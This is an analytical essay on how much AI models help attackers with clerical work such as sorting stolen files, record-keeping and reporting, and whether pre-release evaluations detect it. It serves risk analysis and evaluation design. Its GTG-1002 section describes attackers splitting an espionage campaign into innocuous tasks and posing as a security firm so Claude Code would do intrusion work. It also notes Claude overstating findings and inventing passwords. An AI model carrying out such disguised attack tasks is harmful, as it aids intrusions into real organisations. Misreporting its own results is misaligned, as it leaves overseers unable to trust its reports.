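# Clerical work in AI-assisted harmful operations: how much it helps attackers and whether evaluations detect it

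## What clerical work is in a harmful operation

A group that breaks into a company's computers to steal from it has several jobs to do. One is getting in, which may require finding a software flaw that nobody else has noticed. Few people can do that, and one success may be enough. Another job, after the theft, is searching the stolen files for anything useful. The Record's *Inside Conti leaks* reprints a message in which Conti, a criminal group that locked companies' files and demanded money to unlock them, told a victim that it had downloaded 450 gigabytes of data. At 450 kilobytes a file, about the size of a scanned letter, that would be a million files. They may include an insurance policy or a list of passwords, but nearly all the rest is worthless to a thief. Checking a file is easy, but a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about sixteen months of full-time work to check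 them all.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do some of both jobs. It is still unclear whether attackers gain more from a model that finds flaws or from one that does the reading, filing, buying and writing up. The answer affects what AI developers should test for before they release a model.

### Terms

A harmful operation is an organised effort to cause harm, such as an intrusion into computer networks, a fraud, a covert propaganda campaign, a surveillance programme or a weapons project. Most of the evidence comes from computer security, and so does much of the vocabulary. An exploit is code or a method that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner did not allow. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, so no fix exists when an attacker uses it. The attack chain, which some authors call the kill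 chain, is the sequence of stages in a cyberattack, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Each has an identifying number, so investigators can check that they are describing the same behaviour.

An agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps, rather than only answering questions. A capability evaluation tests, usually before release, whether a model can do tasks that would make it dangerous. Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with a given model than with the best alternative available. For example, if a criminal can already download a script that does the job, a model that writes an equally good script provides almost no uplift.

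### Four functions, and where they blur

Clerical work in a harmful operation consists of record-keeping, triage, logistics and reporting. Record-keeping means tracking which machines the operation has entered, whom it has paid, and what victims have offered in negotiations. Triage means sorting many items, such as stolen files or possible victims, to decide which deserve attention. Logistics covers buying and renewing servers, accounts and supplies, as well as hiring, scheduling and paying people. Reporting means writing up what the operation has done or found for a manager or client.

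In practice, operations handle these functions alongside the technical work. *Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of a leaked database from the ransomware group LockBit, lists tables for victims, negotiation chats, the Bitcoin addresses that received the administrators' money, and invitations to a $777 entry-level partner scheme, which the study describes as a way of scouting for recruits. The same database holds the settings for each copy of the group's malicious software and the matching encryption keys.

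Clerical work is harder to distinguish from technical work when software does it. Suppose an attacker asks a model to write a script that ranks stolen documents by how valuable they look. This is coding if classified by activity and triage if classified by purpose. Classifying by purpose is more useful here because the attacker wanted a ranked list and would have accepted one made by hand. By the same rule, a script that produces a login on somebody else's server is intrusion work, even if it is dull and repetitive. Server upkeep is hard to classify under any rule because the same person often handles both the logistics, such as renting a server and tracking when the lease expires, and the systems administration needed to get it working properly.

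### Three claims that can come apart

The idea that AI helps attackers mostly with drudgery contains three separate claims:

- **A.** Clerical tasks take up much of an operation's labour.
- **B.** Clerical tasks are where AI models add most.
- **C.** Capability evaluations miss that contribution.

The share of an operation's labour that goes to clerical tasks does not determine how much a model would help with them. An operation might spend most of its hours on clerical tasks and still gain little from a model, because cheap labour or ordinary office software already does them well enough. Conversely, an intelligence service that steals far more than it can read may put almost no labour into sorting, because sorting everything would cost too much. A model that read all the stolen material would then add a great deal, even though the service had spent little on the task before.

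Claim C depends on the tests. If B is false, evaluators could leave out clerical tasks and lose nothing important. Even if B is true, C could be false, because a test of long, many-step computer work might happen to measure the skills clerical work needs.

### How much of the labour was clerical before AI agents

The evidence for claim A mostly predates AI agents, so it shows what the work was like when people did it. The most direct study is *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020, revised for a journal in 2021), by the cybercrime researchers Collier, Clayton and two colleagues. They studied "booter" services, which charge a fee to knock a chosen target offline by flooding it with traffic. Many of the customers are video-game players who want to disconnect an opponent. The researchers used the services' own websites and chat channels to recruit people who ran them, and in eleven interview sessions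 asked open questions about the work and how it felt. They then searched an archive of 25 underground forums, with more than 70 million posts going back to 2002, for other people describing similar work.

The interviewees told the researchers that they spent most of their time on tedious support and maintenance. A large booter rents dozens of servers, and somebody has to configure them, keep them running and move everything when a hosting company throws the service out. Somebody also has to help customers whose payments fail or who cannot work out how to use the site. Collier and colleagues found the same pattern in two other trades. One involved Zeus, a program for stealing banking credentials. After its source code leaked, selling the program was no longer profitable, and people earned a living by setting it up and maintaining it for customers who found it too difficult. On underground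 forums, moderators read and approved posts by hand and dealt with abuse reports, often for nothing or for about $20 a month.

Two details in this work bear on claim B, in opposite directions. The researchers remark that groups generally had not automated these routine tasks because they lacked the technical skill. An AI agent that can build the automation on request removes that obstacle. But a forum owner's best alternative to a model was a moderator paid $20 a month, so a model provides uplift only if it improves on that.

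Boredom also limited supply. One former booter operator described losing all motivation after almost a year of scanning and filtering lists of machines. Collier and colleagues treat such burnout as an important reason operators leave, and in the 2020 version they suggest that it could open new ways to disrupt cybercrime. If AI agents take over the dull work, police would have less burnout to exploit.

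The study covers only services whose whole purpose is to support other people's crimes, a limit it acknowledges, so it is not surprising that their workers did support work. The informative findings are how much of this work there was and how little of it resembled hacking. The interviewees all ran English-language services, and nobody recorded their working hours. A good share of what they complained about was also systems administration, which is only partly clerical in the sense used here.

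Conti was a much larger organisation. It sold ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for the key, and split the proceeds with outside partners, called affiliates, who did many of the break-ins. In February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked the group's internal chats. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) read 168,624 of the messages, from 463 user names, and labelled the 666 Bitcoin addresses in the leak by purpose. Of the $31.2 million in expenses they could trace, $21.9 million went to salary addresses and $5.4 million to addresses that received both salaries and reimbursements. One middle manager sent the group's leader a budget of $146,294 a month for 81 people in five teams.

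Conti resembled a fairly ordinary, fairly unpleasant employer. Krebs on Security (2022), a security news site, reports that it paid staff on the 1st and the 15th, that most earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month for repetitive work, and that managers ignored their requests for time off. The group struggled to keep programmers, testers and administrators. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* describes staff who worked alongside the offensive team on ordinary IT tasks, such as maintaining servers, registering domains and managing accounts. Conti also had training manuals, which a disgruntled affiliate leaked in August 2021. It recruited through legitimate job sites, and some of the people it hired did not know what their employer did, so managers also had to work to hide it from them.

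Gray and colleagues ranked the group's members by how many messages they sent and received. The top five were all managers. Between them, they controlled payments, operations, developers and malware builds, and they also sent bulk reminders asking staff for their payment addresses. The researchers concluded that the group's most important members appeared to be those who oversaw the work, administered salaries and approved expenses.

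That conclusion probably relies too heavily on one chat server. According to the researchers, this server was the main place where staff asked for their wages, while negotiations with victims ran through a separate portal and the teams who broke into networks used another chat system. Its logs would therefore make the people who handled pay look central. The salary total doesn't measure clerical labour either, because it also covered programmers, including 16 reverse engineers (people who take software apart to see how it works) in that one manager's budget. In August 2022 the US State Department asked the public for information on five Conti members, whom the researchers describe as highly technical managers, so the people who ran the office overlapped to some extent with those who understood the malware.

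A second analysis of the leak supports this. In *Conti Inc*, Ruellan, Paquet-Clouston and Garcia (2023) used machine learning to group members' conversations by subject and found five: business, technical matters, internal tasking and management, malware, and customer service or problem solving. Only 4% of members had specialised discussions, and the researchers class the other 96% as all-rounders. What members discussed is a poor measure of how they spent their time. Still, nearly everyone at Conti seems to have done administration part of the time, rather than leaving it mostly to one department, and that makes it easy to overlook.

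Terrorist groups have a much stronger reason than criminal businesses not to keep books, since a captured ledger can get their members killed. They keep them anyway, and Jacob Shapiro, a political scientist at Princeton, has spent much of his career studying why. His book *The terrorist's dilemma* argues that the tools leaders use to monitor and discipline their members can also create weaknesses that governments exploit. In 1986 French police seized a large cache of papers belonging to the Basque separatist group ETA at a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them to plan damaging raids. The following year the French arrested one of ETA's top leaders, who was carrying an organisation chart.

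*Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) recounts the ETA story and offers an explanation for why leaders keep records. Leaders cannot watch most of what their operatives do, so when an attack fails, they need a record of many attempts to tell whether the cause was bad luck or laziness. Recruits are scarce and each new one is a security risk, so leaders also need ways to discipline people without dismissing them, which requires knowing who did what. Leaders are often killed or captured, and the group then loses whatever they had not written down.

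The two authors model this as a game between a leader and a small, fixed pool of operatives. In every round the leader would like to use the best operative available, but an operative who can count on being chosen has little reason to work hard. The leader can give him a reason by sometimes choosing someone worse, but the threat is credible only if the leader can recall past performance and the operatives can tell when the leader departs from the policy. Both conditions require memory, which usually means keeping paper records.

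To see how common such paperwork was, Shapiro and Siegel collected 90 memoirs by members of terrorist groups from the 1880s onward. Of these, 57 described serious conflicts between what leaders wanted and what members did, and 65 described at least three levels of authority. Record-keeping that could have helped the authorities appeared in 25, fewer than the ETA story might suggest, though Shapiro and Siegel argue that memoirists leave out paperwork because it bores readers. The closest thing to a comparison of hours is in *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* (Shapiro, 2013), which says that members of the Red Brigades, an Italian group of the 1970s and early 1980s, reported spending more time accounting for their activities than training or preparing attacks. It also mentions spreadsheets in which al-Qaeda in Iraq tracked salary payments to hundreds of fighters.

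The evidence for claim A is consistent across booter operators, an extortion business and armed movements, but it is weak on how much clerical work they do. It also covers large organisations far better than small ones. That matters for what AI might change, since much of this paperwork exists because one person has to rely on others. Princeton Alumni Weekly quotes Shapiro as saying that the paper trail grows with the number of people. The same article mentions al-Qaeda employment contracts with vacation policies. An operation that replaced most of its staff with AI agents would no longer need some of this clerical work, such as writing vacation policies, but the million stolen files would still need sorting.

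### Where the evidence on B and C comes from

The companies that sell the models provide the richest material on claim B, because they can see what users asked for and what the model produced, which outsiders almost never can. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from cyberattacks and scams to surveillance and weapons development. Anthropic labels the groups and people it catches with GTG (Generative Threat Group) numbers; an earlier example is GTG-1002, the suspected state-sponsored campaign it made public in November 2025. In one 2026 case, a Russian espionage actor used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. This description covers both an intrusion task (extracting) and a clerical task (organising) without specifying how much the model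 contributed to each.

But a provider sees only its own platform. If the same group drafts its reports with a rival's model, or sorts its files with an open model on its own machines, Anthropic can't see that part of the operation. The company also chooses which cases to publish, and it says these "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. Nobody can therefore work out what share of misuse is clerical by counting the published cases. The direction of the selection bias is also unclear, although choosing novel cases favours dramatic intrusions, and detection probably does too, because a request to tidy a spreadsheet of names looks like ordinary office work unless something else reveals the user's purpose.

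Safeguards may have the opposite effect. If they stop more exploit requests than filing requests, the remaining misuse will look more clerical than attackers wanted it to be. Anthropic says that safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce the harmful hacking the model can do, and it found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of illicit copying of a model.

Anthropic also judges uplift, which it defines as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, in speed, scale and depth. No investigator watched the same group work without Claude, so the harm the group would have caused without AI is an estimate. Comparing against no AI also makes uplift look larger than comparing against the best available alternative, which may be another company's model. Anthropic argues that faster and broader work across the kill chain is a greater risk than exploits produced at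 scale. This is similar to claim B but not the same, because the kill chain includes plenty of hands-on intrusion.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, complain that security firms have clear incentives to present small experiments as major trends, and that AI companies generally do not release the data behind their reports. They instead studied underground forums, where they gathered 97,895 threads related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later added a sample that runs to July 2026. They argue that a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses is the difficulty of automating the "boring" logistics of administration, customer management and getting the money out. They also argue that AI has so far made far more difference to administrative and logistical tasks than to hacking.

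This is the best independent support for claim B, but it needs careful reading. Hughes and colleagues count phishing emails, fake images and running social media bots as administration and logistics, though much of this is closer to the fraud itself than to the office work behind it. They found almost no discussion of agents handling logistics up to the end of 2025, and took the absence of any market for such tools as a sign that few people had them working. From January 2026 they found some talk of agents, mostly for dull administrative and maintenance tasks and for bots. The evidence also comes only from people who post on open forums, so it excludes closed gangs and state services, and criminals with a profitable method have good reason not to post about it.

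Controlled trials can measure uplift on a specific task, which forums and provider reports cannot. Researchers give some participants a model and others the ordinary alternatives, set both groups the same task, and compare the results. The task must be one that volunteers can attempt safely in the time available and that a marker can score, so the first things researchers cut are months of record-keeping, paying staff, and handling a backlog of files from twenty victims. Laboratory demonstrations without a comparison group provide even less evidence about uplift, and Hughes and colleagues add that what a well-equipped lab can make a model do is a poor guide to what criminals find worthwhile. Expert surveys on the cost of each stage of an attack, such as one from Google DeepMind, cover more of the operation but rely on judgement.

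Claim C requires different evidence, which comes from the evaluations themselves: their tasks, their criteria for success, and what a model has to keep track of along the way. A list of tasks can show that no test included sorting stolen files, but not that the developer would have missed the ability, since a model that does well on long software tasks may well be able to sort files too. Developers may also run unpublished tests, so a published evaluation with no clerical tasks is only weak evidence that nobody tested for clerical ability.

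## When a task is a bottleneck

Suppose a ransomware group employs three clerks to track payments and update its list of victims. Together they work 120 hours a week, enough to handle thirty victims. But the group's leader insists on approving every ransom demand, spends ten minutes on each, and is available for half an hour a week, so only three demands go out each week. If a model did the clerks' work in an hour, the group would save three wages but add no victims. The group might multiply its income if the leader trusted a model to approve demands, even though this would save only half an hour of work a week.

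The leader's approval is the bottleneck, the stage that limits the operation's output. Claim A is that clerical tasks take up much of an operation's labour, measured in hours. Claim B is that models help attackers most with those tasks, which depends largely on whether the tasks are bottlenecks.

### Two models of a faster task

The first model is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer. Suppose a share p of all the work goes to one task, and a tool makes that task s times faster. The rest of the work, 1 − p, takes as long as before, and the task now takes p/s. The operation as a whole speeds up by

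1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a task is 30% of the work, doing it ten times faster makes the whole operation 1.37 times faster. Even if the task took no time at all, the operation would be only 1.43 times faster, because the other 70% of the work remains.

In the slowest-stage model, a group's output equals the capacity of its slowest stage. A group that can enter ten networks a week but sort the data from only two completes two operations a week. If it learns to enter twenty, it still completes two, and unread files pile up faster. If it instead learns to sort faster, its output rises immediately, until it can sort the data from ten networks a week and entry becomes the bottleneck.

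*Constraint Migration* (Phetmanee, 2026) applies this model to cybersecurity and proves that output rises only if every stage tied for slowest gets faster. If the group could also negotiate with only two victims a week, faster sorting alone would not raise its output. The paper also proves that output cannot exceed the capacity of the slowest stage that AI cannot speed up, such as the leader's half hour. Both proofs assume an idealised pipeline with no parallel branches, rework or random delays, and Phetmanee did not test the results on data.

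Which model fits depends mostly on whether people can do each other's jobs. Suppose the group has two people who break into networks and two who sort the data, each working 40 hours a week. Breaking into a network takes 8 hours of work, and sorting its data takes 40. If nobody can do the other job, the slowest-stage model applies. If all four can do both, they can share the 48 hours of work each network takes, and Amdahl's law applies, with entry making up a sixth of the work.

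| Networks entered and sorted per week | Separate roles | Everyone does both |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 | 3.3 |
| Entry ten times faster | 2 | 3.9 |
| Sorting ten times faster | 10 | 13.3 |

Real groups fall somewhere between the two columns. Most of Conti's members discussed many kinds of work, which suggests that an hour saved on one task could often go to another. A model can also move a group from the left column to the right. If it taught the sorters to break in and the intruders to sort, output would rise from 2 to 3.3 without any task becoming faster.

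A task can also limit an operation by going wrong. In what economists call O-ring production, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the quality of the result is the product of the quality of every task. Suppose four of an operation's five steps go right 95% of the time, but the fifth, keeping an accurate list of stolen passwords, goes right only 60% of the time. The operation succeeds 49% of the time. Keeping the list accurate 95% of the time would raise that to 77%, even if the work takes only five minutes a day.

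Gans and Goldfarb add in *O-Ring Automation* (2026) that a worker who no longer has to do one task spends the time on the others and does them better. The value of automating a task therefore depends on which other tasks machines already do. A booter operator who no longer had to answer customers could spend those hours on the attacks, so some of the benefit of automating clerical work would be better technical work.

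Multiplying probabilities is an unreliable way to forecast a real attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the estimated probabilities of success for each phase of an attack that takes over the accounts system of an organisation's network, and gets an overall success rate of 0.084. Test evidence for a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview puts the same rate at 0.60, about seven times as high. The paper does not resolve the discrepancy and uses the higher figure in its estimates of harm. Retries may explain part of the gap, because multiplying treats every failed step as final, while an agent can try again.

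### What security experts estimated

Applying Amdahl's law to a cyberattack requires knowing how the work is divided among its phases. The best available figures come from an expert survey in an appendix to a Google DeepMind paper, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers picked thirteen attacks since 2010 that caused, or could have caused, exceptional harm, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the 2017 theft of personal records from the credit agency Equifax.

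The researchers gave ten offensive security experts from Google two attacks each, with a detailed description of what the attacker did in every phase. The experts estimated how many days a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. Seven attacks got two estimates and six got one, which a second expert then commented on. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 and calculated each phase's share of the total.

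They called any phase that took at least 10% of an attack's resources a bottleneck. This definition is much looser than the slowest-stage model's, because an attack can have several such phases and none of them has to delay the others. Their counts add up to 34 bottlenecks in thirteen attacks. The last column below applies Amdahl's law to each average share.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Overall gain if ten times faster |
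|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Prepares malicious code and other tools | 35.94% | 9 | 1.48 |
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target | 19.20% | 7 | 1.21 |
| Actions on objectives | Does what the attack was for, such as taking data | 17.60% | 5 | 1.19 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to gain control | 9.82% | 4 | 1.10 |
| Delivery | Gets the malicious code to the target | 8.30% | 4 | 1.08 |
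| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines remotely | 6.40% | 3 | 1.06 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 3.20% | 2 | 1.03 |

The shares seem to be averages over all thirteen attacks. They add up to about 100%, and four of them are below 10%, which could not happen if each average covered only the attacks in which that phase was a bottleneck.

Reconnaissance and actions on objectives, where most of the searching and sorting happens, together make up 36.8% of the work. Making both ten times faster speeds up the whole operation by a factor of 1.50, about the same as doing so for weaponization, which is the largest phase by a wide margin. Once weaponization is ten times faster, the other two phases grow from 37% to 54% of the remaining work, and making them ten times faster then speeds up the operation by a further factor of 1.96. In this model, every improvement in writing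 malicious code raises the value of speeding up the rest of the work.

That near-tie depends heavily on one attack. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, discovered in 2020, the attackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used network-management software, which gave them a possible way into thousands of organisations. Without SolarWinds, the average share for actions on objectives falls from 17.60% to 11.00%, and the phase's average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500. If the averages cover all thirteen attacks, the drop in the share implies that the experts attributed about 97% of the SolarWinds effort to that phase. Leaving SolarWinds out also raises the other phases' averages by roughly a twelfth. A tenfold speed-up in weaponization then gives an overall speed-up of about 1.54 times, compared with 1.40 times for the same speed-up in the other two phases together.

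Rodriguez and colleagues call SolarWinds an outlier, which is fair when calculating an average. But it may be the survey's most interesting case for clerical work, because an intelligence service with access to more networks than it can exploit has a serious problem sorting through them. For SolarWinds, making the last phase ten times faster would speed up the whole operation nearly eight times. The survey does not show how much of that phase was spent reading stolen material and how much was spent on hands-on work inside victims' networks.

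The same uncertainty affects the other attacks, because the phases mix clerical work with other work. In the paper's list of real attempts to misuse AI, reconnaissance includes looking up an organisation's staff, which is largely clerical, and reverse engineering security software, which is not. Actions on objectives includes finding sensitive documents in large stores of data, but also automating theft from email accounts. Weaponization includes some office work too, such as generating fake company profiles. A tenfold speed-up of clerical work would therefore bring the gain of 1.50 only if everything in reconnaissance and actions on objectives were clerical. The gain from speeding up just the clerical part of those phases is lower.

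However, work between phases has no row. Somebody has to write notes on what the reconnaissance found, hand them to the people who will break in, and report the result to whoever ordered the attack. The experts may have counted some of this work as part of the phases or left it out. Because they costed each attack separately, the figures don't include running a payroll or tracking twenty victims at once.

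A human-day at a Google salary is also a poor unit for measuring criminal work, because the survey prices a day of reading files the same as a day of writing exploits, whereas Conti paid little for repetitive work. The shares are best read as shares of time rather than cost. An intelligence service would also find it harder than a gang to hire low-paid readers, because it has to trust everyone who sees the material.

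### What happened when programmers got faster

Researchers have not measured how speeding up one stage of work changes a criminal group's output, but they have good data on programmers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who had started using an AI tool with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and counted output at successive stages, from lines of code to finished releases.

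Coding activity, measured in commits (saved bundles of changes), rose by as much as 180%, while the number of projects people worked on rose by 50% and releases rose by only 30%. The comparison is slightly skewed against the tools because the release figure leaves out autonomous agents, which could not publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits still rose by 140%. The gains also shrink from one stage to the next within a single kind of tool. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%.

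People who take up a new tool may be starting a busy period, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on tools without AI. Adopters of Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, settled at 23% more commits, compared with 109% more for adopters of interactive coding agents, which work alongside the developer. A busy period could therefore explain some of the increase but not most of it.

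The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still depended on people, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a September 2026 MIT Sloan article by Eastwood, quotes Demirer as saying that some of these bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people have to do because AI is not good at them.

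Demirer and colleagues describe the pattern with a formula that includes both Amdahl's law and the slowest-stage model as special cases. Its elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. The formula is the same as Amdahl's law when the elasticity is 0.5, and it becomes the slowest-stage model as the elasticity approaches zero. An elasticity of about 0.25 fits the autocomplete data best, so software development is closer to the slowest-stage model than Amdahl's law is.

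With an elasticity of 0.25, making weaponization ten times faster would speed up an average attack in the DeepMind survey by a factor of 1.16 instead of 1.48, and doing the same for reconnaissance and actions on objectives would give 1.17 instead of 1.50. Nobody knows the right elasticity for criminal work, and Demirer and colleagues regard their own fit as suggestive because the model is so simplified. But if attacks resemble software projects at all, the table above overstates the gain from speeding up any single phase alone, whether technical or clerical.

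Bottlenecks also move as the tools improve. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, while autonomous agents could also submit finished changes for review. The agents increased their users' submissions by 72% and their commits by 34%. The researchers expect the gap between code written and software released to narrow as AI takes over later stages. By the same reasoning, an attacker whose model can only write code will be held up by the surrounding work sooner than one whose agent can also sort the data the code collects.

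The GitHub study also shows that the result depends on what counts as output. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, yet total use of each month's new apps did not grow. Measuring attacks raises a similar problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "volume uplift" as the number of attempts per attacker times the number of attackers, divided by the same product without AI. Faster entry could greatly raise that figure while the attackers' income stayed flat because nobody had time to read the files. The victims would still have to pay to clean up their networks, even if the attackers earned nothing.

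Throughput hardly matters for some attacks. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the economic benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, since damaging one link in a chain can cause great harm. An attacker who wants to wipe a power company's computers needs to succeed only once and has no stolen files to sort. Clerical bottlenecks limit high-volume operations, such as extortion, fraud and large-scale espionage, much more than they limit a single act of destruction.

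### Clerical steps in the middle of a chain

These models treat each task separately, whether a person or a machine does it. In practice an agent often does several steps in a row, and the value of automating one step then depends on the steps around it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this. It assumes that a person must check AI output before using it, but that when AI does several consecutive steps, the person checks only the last one.

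Suppose the work is to copy files, catalogue them and summarise what they contain. Each check of the agent's work takes a person 20 minutes, and cataloguing by hand takes 10. If the agent copies and summarises while a person catalogues, the person checks the copying, does the cataloguing and checks the summary, which takes 50 minutes. If the agent does all three steps, the person only checks the summary, which takes 20 minutes, or an average of 25 if one run in five fails and the agent has to start again. Giving the agent the cataloguing therefore saves time, even though a person could do that step faster than they could check it.

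A clerical step can therefore matter far more than the time it takes suggests, because it determines whether an agent can continue unattended or has to wait for a person. The survey of attack phases could not show this, since it assessed each phase separately and for human workers.

The evidence for this comes from ordinary businesses. Researchers who studied records of which tasks people give to Claude found that the steps AI carries out are next to each other in a workflow far more often than they would be by chance. People hand over a smaller share of the work when the steps that suit AI are scattered among steps that don't. Many occupations have no record of the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model generate it, but they found the same clustering in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. Neither source covers criminal work, where errors have different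 consequences. For example, a thief may never find out that they overlooked a valuable document, whereas a company may have to answer for a wrong summary.

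## Keeping records and handing work over

An agent can continue unattended only if it keeps track of where the work stands. Few long operations fit into a single session, so this information has to be stored outside the agent. Usually, the agent writes down what it found, such as which machines it reached and which passwords worked. The agent or another program then organizes these findings into a record of what is finished, what failed and what comes next. The agent in a new session, another agent or a person reads the record and continues the work.

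People can get by with poor notes because they remember much of what they did. A language model retains nothing from a session unless the software around it saves the text and supplies it again. Even within a session, a model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window, and long jobs can fill it. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tasks that each run over several sessions, and the web-search tasks produced an average of about 122,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

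Larger context windows do not fully solve the problem. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that learn something early and later act as if they had not, although the information may still be in the window. For example, an agent sees a command fail and later tries a nearly identical one. Parallel work makes record-keeping even more important. Ten agents working on the same network share no memory, so one may spend an hour looking for a password that another has already found.

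Legitimate programmers have the same difficulty. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) includan exercise in which the reader has an agent write a handover file, opens a new session without the old conversation, and checks whether the agent can identify the finished work, the current obstacle and the next check. The new session should need "only what is true", rather than everything that happened. This makes the method efficient, but also means a false entry can mislead whoever reads the file next.

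### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known example of an attacker's agents keeping such records comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that it broke into a handful of them. In the ten days after detecting the group, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

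The operators had built a framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to copies of Claude without revealing the wider purpose. They also posed as a security firm running defensive tests. A person entered a target, and the agents mapped its network, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, collected passwords, and copied data, which they sorted by intelligence value. Most of the tools were common open-source programs for security testing, and the group's own code mainly connected them to the model.

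Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, decided what data to take, and approved the other main escalations, which were moving from reconnaissance to exploitation and using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network. In its shorter summary of the case, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, the model spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and review took five to twenty minutes.

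The reviews could be this short only because the model wrote up its work first. It also kept structured files throughout the campaign, listing the services it had discovered, the passwords and data it had taken, the techniques it had used and how far each attack had progressed. According to Anthropic, these files let operators hand work to one another, resume after interruptions and plan next steps. Anthropic also found evidence suggesting that the group gave other teams its access for longer operations, but it does not say whether those teams used the files.

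The report is less clear about how much of the record-keeping the model did. In one passage, the framework's control software tracks the state of each attack and combines results from different sessions. In another, Claude maintains the context over several days. Both could be true, but they imply different amounts of uplift. An ordinary database can track which stage each of thirty targets has reached, much as LockBit's database tracked its victims, but it can't read pages of scan results and decide which few lines the next worker needs. The model therefore probably contributed more by writing the records than by storing them.

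This work is also easy to miss in a technical account of the campaign. MITRE ATT&CK's list of the campaign's techniques has no entry called record-keeping, although three entries describe parts of it. The automatic documentation appears under "Generate Content", and the continuity between sessions appears in an entry about servers. The storage of the documentation files appears under data staging, which normally means gathering stolen data in one place before removing it.

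### False entries

Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Such errors can do more damage in a shared record than in a conversation, because Claude may plan hours of work in the next session around a password that never worked.

The attackers therefore had to check the results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This checking used up some of the labour that automatic notes had saved. Anthropic does not say how much, but a review of two to twenty minutes leaves little time to test a long list of claims by hand. The attackers may have done more of the checking elsewhere or accepted many errors.

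GTG-50020, a later Russian-speaking criminal operation described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, automated some of this checking. Its workflow retested findings and added them to a running report only if they still gave access. This suits passwords, which either work or don't, but a claim that a stolen document is important would be much harder to check.

An experiment on simulated household chores suggests that controlling what goes into a record can matter more than having one. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), a fairly small model completed 61.2% of the chores with no memory of earlier attempts. Saving memories without the system's two tests for which ones to admit raised this by about 12 percentage points, to 73.4%. Applying both tests added about 23 more, for a total of 96.3%. These memories were lessons from past attempts rather than notes on an unfinished job, so the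 figures can't be applied directly to a case like GTG-1002.

### The dispute over the report

Several security researchers doubted that the campaign was as novel or as autonomous as Anthropic suggested. *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, an article from the German technology publisher heise, quotes Daniel Card calling Anthropic's report "a marketing stunt". It also quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who did not believe that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) describes a wider complaint in the industry that the AI's role was unclear.

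In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that help defenders recognise the same attackers. He also said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements.

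Klein conceded much of the argument about autonomy, telling CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and took a lot of human work, and that after reconnaissance a person had to review Claude's results before it moved to the next step. The 80 to 90% figure refers to tactical work, so it seems to leave out building the framework. Klein estimated that without Claude the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary to say that the model had made thousands of requests, often several per second, rather than thousands per second.

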